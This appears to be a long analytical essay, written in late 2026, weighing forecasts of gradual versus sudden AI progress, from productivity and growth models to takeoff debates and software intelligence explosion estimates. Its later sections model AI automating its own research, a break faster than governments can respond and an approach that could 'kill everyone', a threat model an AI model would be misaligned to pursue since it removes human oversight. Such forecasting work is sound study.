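That had not happened on a large scale by late 2026. Todd found that the cost of renting AI chips rose by 30% over four months early in the year, though it normally falls by about 30% a year. Anthropic complained in its filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft wouldn't sell it all the capacity it needed. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that a shortage today can't show what prices will be once the data centres under construction open. The US had about 57 gigawatts of capacity in September, according to CNA's *Financing of historic AI buildout raises systemic risks in US, researcher says*,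 and Van Nieuwerburgh wrote in his October update that he expects companies to add 188 more by 2032.

A second possibility is that AI is useful but firms need time to reorganise around it. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue that this makes productivity look worse before it looks better. For example, suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit a day. If it moves five of them to redesigning its work around AI, output falls to 95. Official statistics show a 5% fall in productivity because they count the five employees' wages as a cost but don't count the new procedures as output. Two years later, the redesign is finished and the same 100 people produce 110 units. Measured productivity has risen by 16%, but part of that gain is a return on the earlier, uncounted investment. On a graph, the fall and later rise look roughly like a J.

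When the three economists adjusted for uncounted investment related to computers and software, they estimated that US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than the official figure. Electricity was similarly slow to benefit factories. They gained little from replacing a steam engine with one big electric motor, and much more decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building.

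Slow purchasing adds to the delay. John O'Connell, a consultant writing in Kiplinger, says a large company takes nine to ten months to get from first evaluation to signed contract, by which time several newer models are available. If reorganisation is the main cause of the delay, firms that adopted AI early should start to pull ahead of similar firms that adopted it later, and customers should spend more the longer they have used it. Anthropic's filing fits the second prediction. By September 2026, a group of its customers was spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. But many of them are software companies, which had less to reorganise than a hospital or a bank.

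The statistics may also miss some of the benefits. ChatGPT has about 100 million paying users, only 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). More than a billion people therefore pay nothing, and gross domestic product leaves out almost all the value they get. In 2025 Avinash Collis and Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would want to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98, which for 82 million users comes to about $97 billion a year.

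If this were the main explanation, people would become less and less willing to give AI up, while profits and measured productivity stayed flat. Users would benefit, but benefits they don't pay for wouldn't help a data centre's owner repay its loans. Overbuilding could therefore ruin investors even if the technology turned out to be as useful as they had hoped. After Britain's railway mania of the 1840s, investors lost heavily, but passengers continued to use the railways.

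## Why do some expect a gradual decade despite rising investment?

People who expect a gradual decade may mean that AI's capability will rise slowly, or that AI will change work and the economy slowly however capable it becomes. The proofs of autumn 2026 are strong evidence against some versions of the first claim but have little bearing on the second, because a proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't change how a hospital or an insurance company works.

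Some people expect gradual progress despite rising investment because each tenfold increase in training compute has produced roughly the same gain in capability, and large jumps are rare in the history of technology. Money also can't increase adoption as directly as it buys chips, because customers have to change how they work.

### Erdil's forecast from revenue

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Ege Erdil (2025) expected AI to take about 20 years to automate all remote work (jobs that people can do from home). He gave it a 30% chance of happening within ten years. No benchmark measures progress towards that goal, so he used the AI industry's revenue to measure it. He estimated that people worldwide earn about $20 trillion a year from remote work, and assumed that AI would have automated it once the industry's annual revenue reached about that amount.

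Nvidia's revenue was then running at about $157 billion a year, so it had to double seven times, which would take seven years at one doubling a year. Erdil instead expects the growth rate to fall by around 30% with every doubling. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes 1.4 years and the seventh takes 8.5, for a total of 26 years. He cites the internet industry as a precedent. Its revenue doubled every year in the 1990s but, adjusted for inflation, has doubled at most twice since.

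The $20 trillion target is easy to dispute because AI may cost much less than the people it replaces. If it did the same work for a tenth of the price, the target would be $2 trillion, and Nvidia's revenue would reach it in about six years even with Erdil's slowdown.

Growth has also been faster than Erdil expected. If growth in OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue slowed in the same way from its recent pace, that revenue would reach $20 trillion in about 13 years, around the end of 2039. This is roughly five years earlier than his median, though two fast-growing developers are a less representative sample than Nvidia's customers.

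Erdil also observed that revenue per AI chip had stayed flat since ChatGPT appeared, and he saw no reason to expect a dramatic rise before AI had automated much of the economy. But Anthropic's revenue per dollar spent on computing has already more than tripled in a year.

Erdil's argument from computing power has held up better. He assumes that AI will at first need at least as much computing power as the brains it replaces, and estimates that a brain performs 10^15 operations a second. At the end of 2024, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips equalled about four million brains. Matching humanity's eight billion brains would take 11 more doublings, or until the end of 2035 if the total doubled every year. Matching a tenth of them would take about three fewer doublings. Erdil acknowledges that nobody knows whether AI will use computing power more or less efficiently than brains do. A large difference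 either way would move the date by years.

Erdil thinks AI is unlikely to shorten the wait by improving its own software. He gives about a 10% chance that, at some point in the decade, algorithms will improve ten times faster than now while the world's computing power at most doubles. METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled doesn't test this, because Anthropic was buying more computing power throughout.

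### Ruthenis's bear case

A month before Erdil, the AI safety researcher Thane Ruthenis (2025) made a more pessimistic argument about the technology itself in *A Bear Case*. He thought language models were good at particular problems that resembled their training data, but could fail at a very similar problem that any person with the same skill would solve. He expected agents to keep failing at long tasks, because the longer a task runs, the less it resembles the training data. He also expected reinforcement learning to help where a computer can check the answer, and hardly at all elsewhere.

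Ruthenis therefore expected language models to become useful tools by the 2030s, but not to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. But he wrote that if AI solved mathematics, he couldn't estimate the consequences, and his other predictions might no longer hold.

AI has settled several of the most famous problems in mathematics, though it hasn't solved the whole field. So anyone who takes Ruthenis's exception seriously should give his other predictions much less weight. The part about checkable answers holds up better, because models are still weaker at research that needs judgement, though METR's ratings suggest they are improving there too.

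In his bear case, Ruthenis forecast slow progress followed by a sudden break. He thought that someone would probably find a different approach to AI in the 2030s, and that by default it would kill everyone within a year.

### Learning on the job

A language model's training normally ends before customers get it, so it doesn't become more useful with experience, as a new employee does. In June 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that this lack of continual learning was the main reason companies weren't using AI for more of their work. That October, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel that agents would need about a decade to overcome this and other weaknesses.

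Suppose a model gets 80% of a firm's tasks right and never improves. A new employee starts at 60% but makes a third fewer mistakes each month than the month before. The employee overtakes the model after two months and gets about 96% right after six. The firm would keep the employee, even though the model would have scored higher on a test on the first day.

People also learn from far fewer examples than AI models do. The software entrepreneur Steve Newman (2025), in *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, points out that a teenager learns to drive in under 100 hours, while Waymo was still working towards driving in snow after its cars had logged millions of hours. He suspects that models also lack judgement and insight, but says he doesn't know exactly what is missing.

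One reply is that models can learn within a single session from what the user gives them. Newman doubted this in August 2025 because models struggled with ARC-AGI puzzles, which give only a few examples of each rule and which a model that learns this way should be able to solve. Models have since nearly completed ARC-AGI-2 and done well on ARC-AGI-3, so Newman's evidence no longer supports his doubt.

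However, the limited evidence on whether models can learn over months, such as Epoch AI's board-game test, still favours the sceptics. Developers can partly make up for this weakness by releasing better models every few months, but a new model still won't know details such as why a particular customer hates being phoned.

If a developer solves continual learning, progress could be abrupt. Thousands of copies of a model could work in different jobs and pool what they learned, which human employees can't do. Patel expects a large jump in the value of AI at that point, so his argument gives reason to expect slow progress only until then.

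### How the predictions have fared

In early 2025, Newman's *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* described the slowest and fastest paths he could defend. On the slow path, AI only doubles the speed of AI researchers' work, and by 2035 it has changed daily life about as much as the smartphone did. METR's estimate for Anthropic is already close to that doubling, although it measures the models' progress rather than the researchers' work.

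| Prediction | Made by | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 will improve on GPT-4.5 by less than GPT-4.5 did on GPT-4 | Ruthenis, March 2025 | Overtaken: roughly 13 ECI points, against 11 |
| AI will probably beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | Ruthenis, March 2025 | Too early: AI nearly completed the hardest tier in September 2026 |
| Longer reasoning will not lead to AI solving mathematics | Ruthenis, March 2025 | Largely overtaken |
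| Reports of AI making discoveries by itself will prove misleading | Ruthenis, March 2025 | Overtaken in mathematics |
| Reinforcement learning will not help much where answers are hard to check | Ruthenis, March 2025 | Partly holding |
| Growth in AI revenue will slow | Erdil, April 2025 | Not yet: the leading developers are growing about as fast as in 2025 |
| On the slow path, agents still mostly disappoint after 2030 | Newman, early 2025 | Already doubtful for software and AI research |
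| Even on the fast path, AGI is unlikely before the end of 2028 | Newman, early 2025 | Not yet due |
| Even odds that AI can do a small firm's taxes from start to finish by 2028 | Patel, June 2025 | Not yet due |

The failed predictions are mostly about mathematics and test scores, where a computer can check the work, while those that still stand are mostly about messy jobs or have deadlines that haven't arrived. The verdict on GPT-5 is also a little unfair to Ruthenis, because he was predicting the gains from larger pretraining runs, and GPT-5, unlike GPT-4.5, could reason at length before answering.

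### AI as normal technology

The best-known argument for slow effects is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to transform the economy. Narayanan said in a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, that this would take decades, not months or years.

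In slides on the same argument, Narayanan divides the process into four stages. Researchers develop a capability, companies turn it into products, early users try them, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Better models directly speed up only the first stage. For example, a model that can review contracts still needs software that works with a law firm's records, lawyers who know when to trust it, and rules about who is liable for its mistakes. American air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the costs of the delay are well known.

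Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, add that neither a disappointing model nor a new breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis, because it doesn't depend on how fast capability rises. The mathematical results of 2026 therefore don't refute it, but the thesis is also hard to test, and they concede that many readers find it almost tautological. If large firms reorganised around AI within a year or two of a new capability, and productivity rose to match, that would be clear evidence against it. So far few American employees use AI daily, which fits their view.

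AI could also lower the barriers to its own adoption. A firm has to reorganise to use a tool, but much less to employ a worker who reads the manuals, asks colleagues questions and adjusts to how the firm works. If AI became that adaptable, adoption could speed up sharply. The speed of AI's effects would then depend on capability, specifically on whether developers can solve continual learning.

AI companies are already an exception to slow adoption. At Anthropic, for example, Claude quickly took the lead on about a quarter of research and development. Staff at these companies know the technology and don't need a regulator's permission to use it on their own code. METR estimates that AI accounts for most of Anthropic's speed-up, which makes it hard to maintain Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 claim that AI was nowhere close to improving itself. They would answer that self-improvement can't remove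 obstacles outside the lab, and nothing that has happened at Anthropic refutes that.

The two have kept applying their argument to new evidence. Their list of essays, *At a glance*, includes one from June 2026 on why AI hasn't replaced software engineers and, in their view, won't. In another, from August, they use two case studies to argue that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research.

### The weakest link

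Even fast adoption may have limited effects if AI can't do every part of a job. Suppose a drug takes ten years to reach patients, and nine of those are spent on clinical trials. An AI that did all the rest instantly would bring it to market only a year sooner. Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law:

gain = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the work that AI takes over, and s is how many times cheaper AI makes it. If AI does 90% of the work at no cost, the gain is 1/0.1, or tenfold. In a firm of 100 people, the 90 whose work AI has taken over could join the ten doing the rest, and the firm would produce ten times as much. It could produce no more than that while people still had to do the other 10%, however capable the AI became. If AI made the 90% ten times cheaper instead of free, the gain would be 5.3-fold.

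A tenfold gain is hardly a small effect, since achieving it within ten years would take growth of 26% a year. The limit is also higher if people can make do with less of whatever AI can't produce. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, assume an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 0.5. Amdahl's law corresponds to an elasticity of zero, where the economy needs every task in fixed proportions. For an elasticity σ below 1, the largest possible gain from free automation is:

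largest gain = (1 / (1 − p))^(1 / (1 − σ))

| Share of tasks automated at no cost | Largest gain, fixed proportions | Yearly growth if it takes ten years | Largest gain, elasticity of 0.5 | Yearly growth if it takes ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4-fold | 3.6% | 2-fold | 7.4% |
| 50% | 2-fold | 7.2% | 4-fold | 15% |
| 90% | 10-fold | 26% | 100-fold | 58% |

Weak links therefore support a forecast of gradual growth if AI automates perhaps a third of the economy's tasks in a decade, but not if it automates nine tenths. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, as reported in Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), AI does nearly a third of the economy's work by 2030 and output is 32% higher than without AI. In their modest scenario, AI does 4% of the work and output is 1.6% higher. They don't say how likely either scenario is.

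Other models with weak links give very different results. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti fitted one to the history of automation and found that AI would make output only 4% higher by 2040. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) objects that a model based on the past 40 years can't incorporate what people have learned about AI in the last five. The model also treats ideas about AI like any other ideas, so it can't represent AI improving itself. In Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, the economy can grow by more than 20% a year once AI has automated 30% of tasks, a result that surprised even Epoch. At that rate, output would double in under four years, which would use up the twofold gain in the table unless investment or further automation added to it.

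Some work will be hard for AI to speed up for a long time. The Korea Times' *From AI boom to economic bust* (2026) gives childcare, elder care, construction and hospitality as examples. It calculates that doubling productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, about a fifth of the American economy, would raise total output by only 20%. Even that assumes people want twice as much law and banking. If they want goods and services in the same proportions as before, output would rise by 11%, according to Amdahl's law.

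### Acemoglu's 0.7%

The lowest well-known forecast is from Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize in 2024. That year he estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, by about 0.7% over ten years. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* (2026) compares his inputs with those of Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula and got an estimate ten times as large.

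| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those that firms can profitably automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of the cost of those tasks | 53.5% | 57% |
| Product: gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Aghion and Bunel's inputs are each at most about three times Acemoglu's, but the formula multiplies them, so the differences compound. The length of the task list matters most. Even if firms automated every task on Acemoglu's list and saved 80% of the labour cost, the gain would be only 8.6%, so a much larger forecast would require a longer list.

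Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, disputes the list of tasks behind Acemoglu's estimate. Erdil's own timelines are long by the standards of AI researchers, but he thinks economists badly underestimate the technology. Acemoglu's 20% comes from a 2023 study of what language models could help with, and his 23% from research on computer vision. Erdil accepts that the result is reasonable for a slightly better version of the AI of that time, but he expects most of the gains to come from tasks that AI couldn't yet do at all. As an illustration, he reproduces a 2016 table of AI's abilities by the researcher Andrew Ng, which doesn't include programming, mathematics or answering questions.

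Events since then favour Erdil on what AI can do, and Acemoglu's forecast of slow effects depends mainly on an assumption about capability that no longer seems safe. Acemoglu's figure is still close to the measured effect, since Fortune (2026) reports that Bank of America put AI's contribution at only about 0.1% in May 2026. But both forecasts imply a small effect in the early years, so this can't show which will be right about 2034.

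### An explosion of capability with 4% to 5% growth

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that an explosion in AI capability is already happening, but still consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, and have bet that American output per person won't grow by 15% or more in any year up to 2033.

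They advise forecasters to ask first how much richer people will be, then work out the growth rate. Doubling income in 15 years takes growth of 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. If growth stayed at 2% for the first five years, it would have to average 6.1% over the next ten for income to double on schedule.

Moll and Imas then list what has to go right for double-digit growth:

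- AI automates work quickly across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things AI produces.
- Somebody can afford to buy the extra output, and firms invest to make it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy too much of the gain.
- AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

When something becomes cheap, people often spend a smaller share of their income on it, as they did with food once farming became efficient. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects spending to move towards goods and services whose value depends on the person providing them. As AI made everything else cheaper, those other things would count for less in the growth figures.

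Rungcharoenkitkul (2026) argues in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, that automation on a huge scale would raise investment's share of output and reduce consumers' share. This could leave AI developers with too small a market to reward further innovation.

A list of conditions like this can make almost any outcome look unlikely. If each had a 70% chance and they were independent, all five would hold only 17% of the time. But they aren't independent, because an AI able to automate the whole economy could probably automate research too. The five conditions also may not all be necessary. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth reaches 15% a year even though faster innovation adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030. Moll and Imas's case is strongest on the speed of automation, because the low rates of daily use support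 it.

Their baseline is also high by most forecasters' standards. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but economic growth of only 2.5% a year, compared with the usual forecast of 2%.

At these growth rates, AI companies would find it hard to earn what investors need. The American economy produces roughly $32 trillion a year. After six years, growth of 2.5% instead of 2% would add about $1.1 trillion to yearly output, less than a third of the $3.55 trillion in revenue that Van Nieuwerburgh calculates the data centres will require. Growth of 4.5% would add about $5.6 trillion, and AI companies would have to collect almost two thirds of it to reach that revenue. They could also earn money abroad,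 or take over spending that now goes to wages and older software. Without a good deal of both, investors could be disappointed even if the economy grew at a rate economists would call extraordinary.

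## Why do others expect a sudden break?

In 2018, many people who thought about advanced AI expected a "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from minor to overwhelming influence almost at once. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) argued for a slower one. Its author, Paul Christiano, is an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training of language models from human feedback. His well-known "slow" forecast still has the world economy growing by about 18% a year, when even 4.5% would astonish most economists. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known defender of a sharp break.

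### How fast is a slow takeoff?

Christiano, in a definition that AI Impacts reproduces, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year. The world economy now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in 23 years, and Moll and Imas doubt that advanced economies will soon reach even 10%. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier used "slow" only for takeoffs that last decades or centuries.

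Christiano's main reason for expecting gradual progress is that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself. Somebody will therefore probably build AI that falls a little short of human ability first, and people would use it widely because it would already be extremely valuable. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he attributes the disagreement to whether weaker systems will have transformed the world before powerful AI exists.

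To test the definition on a simple case, suppose AI's output adds to what people produce and triples every year. World output would first double within a year as AI went from producing as much as people to producing three times as much as people. Over the previous four years, AI's output would have risen from about 1% of people's to 100%. With even slight growth in what people produced, total output would already have doubled in those four years, so the takeoff would be slow. If AI's output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced only an eighth as much as people. AI would have raised total output by about an eighth over the previous four years, so the takeoff would be fast.

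Christiano originally gave a fast takeoff a 30% chance. He later raised that to between 40% and 50% in a comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*.

### Yudkowsky's reasons

Yudkowsky was already arguing for a sharp break in 2008. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Yudkowsky's debate that year with the economist Robin Hanson, who expected AI to resemble the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with each invention making others possible over decades or centuries. Yudkowsky compared AI with human evolution instead. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzees' and have much the same structure, but people can do things chimpanzees can't come close to doing, such as going to the Moon. He argued that a modest improvement to an AI could make a similar difference.

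Christiano replies that evolution wasn't selecting for technology. An ape that was slightly better at inventing things gained little from it, so the ability could improve quickly once it began to matter. AI developers are already working hard on every ability they think is valuable, which leaves fewer easy gains.

Yudkowsky also expects AI to feed back into its own development, like a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction dies out if each fission triggers slightly less than one more on average, but if the average is slightly above one, it keeps growing until something stops it.

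He also doesn't expect much economic warning. Laws and slow-moving institutions could keep weaker AI from raising output much, and AI that can get around them might arrive before output has grown much. Narayanan and Kapoor use the same obstacles to argue that AI's effects will be gradual. On Christiano's definition, however, slow adoption makes a fast takeoff more likely, because it delays the four-year doubling of output that has to come first in a slow takeoff.

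Events have partly supported both Yudkowsky and Christiano. AI has proved famous theorems while economic growth remains ordinary, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But the general capability of public models has risen fairly steadily, as Christiano expected. In 2022, Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so in July 2025. This favors Yudkowsky only slightly, since both thought it unlikely.

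### When AI does the research

Researchers have since modeled the idea of a chain reaction. In a software intelligence explosion, AI improves AI software, which makes progress faster and faster with little or no growth in hardware. Software matters most here because a lab can use a better program almost immediately, while new chip factories take years to build.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, starts with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double AI's efficiency, so the same chips can now run two AI researchers. That doubling took two months. If the next one takes three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and progress speeds up. If it takes six, they need three months, and progress slows down.

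The quantity that decides between these outcomes is r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Each software doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but twice as many AI researchers are doing it. If AI does all the research, then:

time for a doubling = time for the previous doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

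| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Fifth doubling | Time for five doublings | Limit on the total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 19.7 months | 59 months | None |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 30 months | None |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 3.8 months | 24 months | 55 months |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 1.5 months | 17 months | 20.5 months |

When r is 2, the time per doubling shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into 20.5 months. Software can't become infinitely good, so the formula must stop working before then. It may still describe the first several doublings, which would be enough to overwhelm most plans that assume a decade of gradual progress.

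A low r doesn't guarantee slow progress either. Forethought thinks a lab could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers soon after automating their work, and that the first doubling might then take only a month. If so, software would improve about 30-fold in the first 300 days even with an r of 0.7. At nine ECI points for every tenfold gain in effective compute, that improvement would add 13 or 14 points, about as much as the best models have recently gained in a year with the help of more and better chips.

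### How large is r?

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates that efficiency on a fixed set of tasks rose about 2.5-fold a year, while staff numbers at leading labs grew about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these growth rates gives an r of 1.07. Tadepalli also collects earlier estimates by Ho and Whitfill, Davidson and Houlden, and Erdil and colleagues.

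| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but only one of the ranges lies entirely above 1. Small differences in the value matter a great deal. If it were 1.07 and the first doubling took six months, the fifth would still take five months, and the limit would be more than eleven years away.

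Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They calculate that progress could become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half of full automation, if nothing else got in the way. The result depends on how fast software is already improving when AI takes over the research. With a starting doubling time of six months, the simple formula gives about 19 months to reach a tenfold pace if r is 1.9, and just over four years if it is 1.2.

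The formula also assumes that AI does all the research, which it doesn't yet. In Tadepalli's model, AI takes over gradually, and an explosion requires both that AI quickly becomes more efficient at the tasks it can already do and that it quickly takes over the rest. If only its efficiency improves, the work that people still do limits overall progress, as in Amdahl's law. If AI only takes over more tasks, the lab has to divide the same computing power among more of them.

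Tadepalli estimates that the second condition is probably easier to meet. Each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still do, but that figure relies on METR's tidy tasks, and real research is harder for agents. When he varied all the inputs across their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. He warns against reading that 49% as the probability of an explosion.

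The biggest unknown is how fast efficiency is improving. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains produced an explosion, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves sixfold each year, which would raise r from 1.07 to about 2.1. But they measured the compute needed to train a model with a given overall capability, whereas an automated workforce depends on the compute needed to run models.

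### Can software improve without more chips?

These estimates come from years when labs were also buying far more computing power. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from running more experiments. If so, a lab with millions of AI researchers but no new chips could have far more ideas than it could test.

Redwood Research uses a Cobb-Douglas formula with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. Under this formula, if compute is fixed, doubling the AI workforce increases research effort only 1.46-fold, and each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 0.55) times as long as the last. Progress then speeds up only if r is above 1.8, and only one central estimate in the table is that high. Redwood considers labour exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would move the threshold from 3.3 down to 1.4.

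Davidson's main reply is that better software also reduces the compute each experiment needs. If a lab needs half as much compute to train a model of a given ability, it can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. Labour and experiments then grow together, and the threshold goes back to 1.

A sceptic can answer that experiments on small models may reveal little about the largest ones. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, which supports this worry. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson responds that the biggest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the previous decade, so fewer and fewer experiments close to that size were possible, yet algorithms kept improving. OpenAI also predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

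The objection is stronger if compute and labour can't easily replace each other. With an elasticity of substitution σ below 1 and equal weights on the two, even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers could speed up progress only by a limited amount:

maximum speed-up = 2^(σ / (1 − σ))

| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed-up with fixed compute |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2-fold |
| 0.71 | 6-fold |
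| 0.83 | 32-fold |
| 0.91 | About 1,000-fold |
| 1 | No limit |

Epoch AI has pointed to an estimate of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If the same figure applied to AI research, an explosion would stop almost immediately. Davidson thinks the figure for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1. He argues that factory studies can't show what happens when the workforce grows a thousandfold, because they typically cover changes of about twofold in the ratio of workers to machines. They also measure the effect of more workers rather than cleverer ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that a lab would progress six times as fast if its typical researcher were as good as its best.

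The evidence from AI labs is divided. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu fitted two models to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In the first model, labour can readily replace compute. The second assumes that useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, and in that model labour can't replace compute and a software explosion is impossible. Nobody outside the labs knows which model is closer to the truth.

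In spring 2025, Davidson estimated a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware. That would add about 45 ECI points, slightly more than the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra.

In practice, hardware would keep improving too. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, also considers AI that designs better chips and AI that helps manufacture more of them. Davidson's earlier model for the funder Open Philanthropy included growth in computing power. He used it to estimate how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of the world's cognitive work to being able to do all of it. He put the odds at roughly even that this would take less than three years, and roughly one in four that it would take less than one.

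### Training takes time

Even a lab with plenty of chips has to wait for its models to train. According to Chan and colleagues, the largest training runs can take three months or more, but with an r of 2, the fourth doubling in the earlier table would take only about two months.

To improve itself, AI has to design a better model, train it and put it to work. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the doublings can converge on a finite date only if the time needed for this whole loop shrinks towards zero. If the loop has a minimum length and each new model improves on the last by the same factor, growth settles into a steady exponential. The growth rate can keep rising only if that factor keeps rising, and even then the curve never becomes vertical.

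Forethought points out that labs could use part of any efficiency gain to save time. If training became 30 times as efficient, a lab could finish training in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. Ord accepts that loops will get shorter but doubts that they can shrink indefinitely. He thinks progress could plausibly speed up, settle at a much faster steady rate, and finally level off.

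This would still feel sudden to anyone outside the lab. If a lab cut the time it takes to develop each generation of models from a year to a month, it could produce twelve generations in a year, and governments would have about a month to respond to each.

### A new method

Progress could also break from its trend if something replaced today's language models. *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, another essay by Scott Alexander, describes a world in which one key insight takes AI from far below human level to human level or beyond. *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, which gives the views of Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, describes the main disagreement as whether progress will come from existing systems moving along their present curves or from new ones that improve much faster.

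A faster-improving method needn't cause a jump. Suppose today's best models score 168 on the ECI and gain 14 points a year, while a new kind of model scores only 120 but gains 60. The new kind takes the lead after about a year, and from then on the record rises more than four times as fast, but without a jump. Anyone testing the new kind would have predicted this, just as anyone following aeroplanes could have predicted that ocean liners would lose their speed record.

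A jump is more likely if a method doesn't work at all until somebody finds the last missing piece, or if a lab develops it in secret. The jump could be large because the new method could immediately use data centres built for language models.

AlexNet and the first reasoning models are the precedents in AI, but both were fairly small jumps, and two cases are too few to usefully estimate how likely a bigger one is. AI agents may make a discovery that causes a bigger jump more likely by testing ideas that people never had time to try, although agents still lack research taste.

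### Models the public hasn't seen

Steady progress inside a lab sometimes looks like a jump to the public. Suppose a lab's best model gains 14 ECI points a year, but the lab releases nothing for 18 months. Its customers then see a 21-point gain in one day. By AI Impacts' method this isn't a discontinuity, because 21 points is 18 months of progress at the lab's usual rate.

If the pace of progress inside the lab doubled during the wait, as METR estimates it has at Anthropic, the release would bring a gain of 42 points and put the public record 18 months ahead of its trend. People outside the lab would see its acceleration as a sudden jump.

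Something like this has happened on a smaller scale. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about half a year before releasing it. Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 without making it generally available, and Redwood judged it much better than any public model at the time.

The gap between the AI that companies use internally and the AI they sell may now be large. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both held models far more powerful than those they sold, and that some of their staff wanted to keep future ones for internal use only. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted by Zvi, says the companies use AI with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary customers. That could get them much better results even from the same model. Neither report gives test scores, so "far more powerful" could mean several months of progress or several years.

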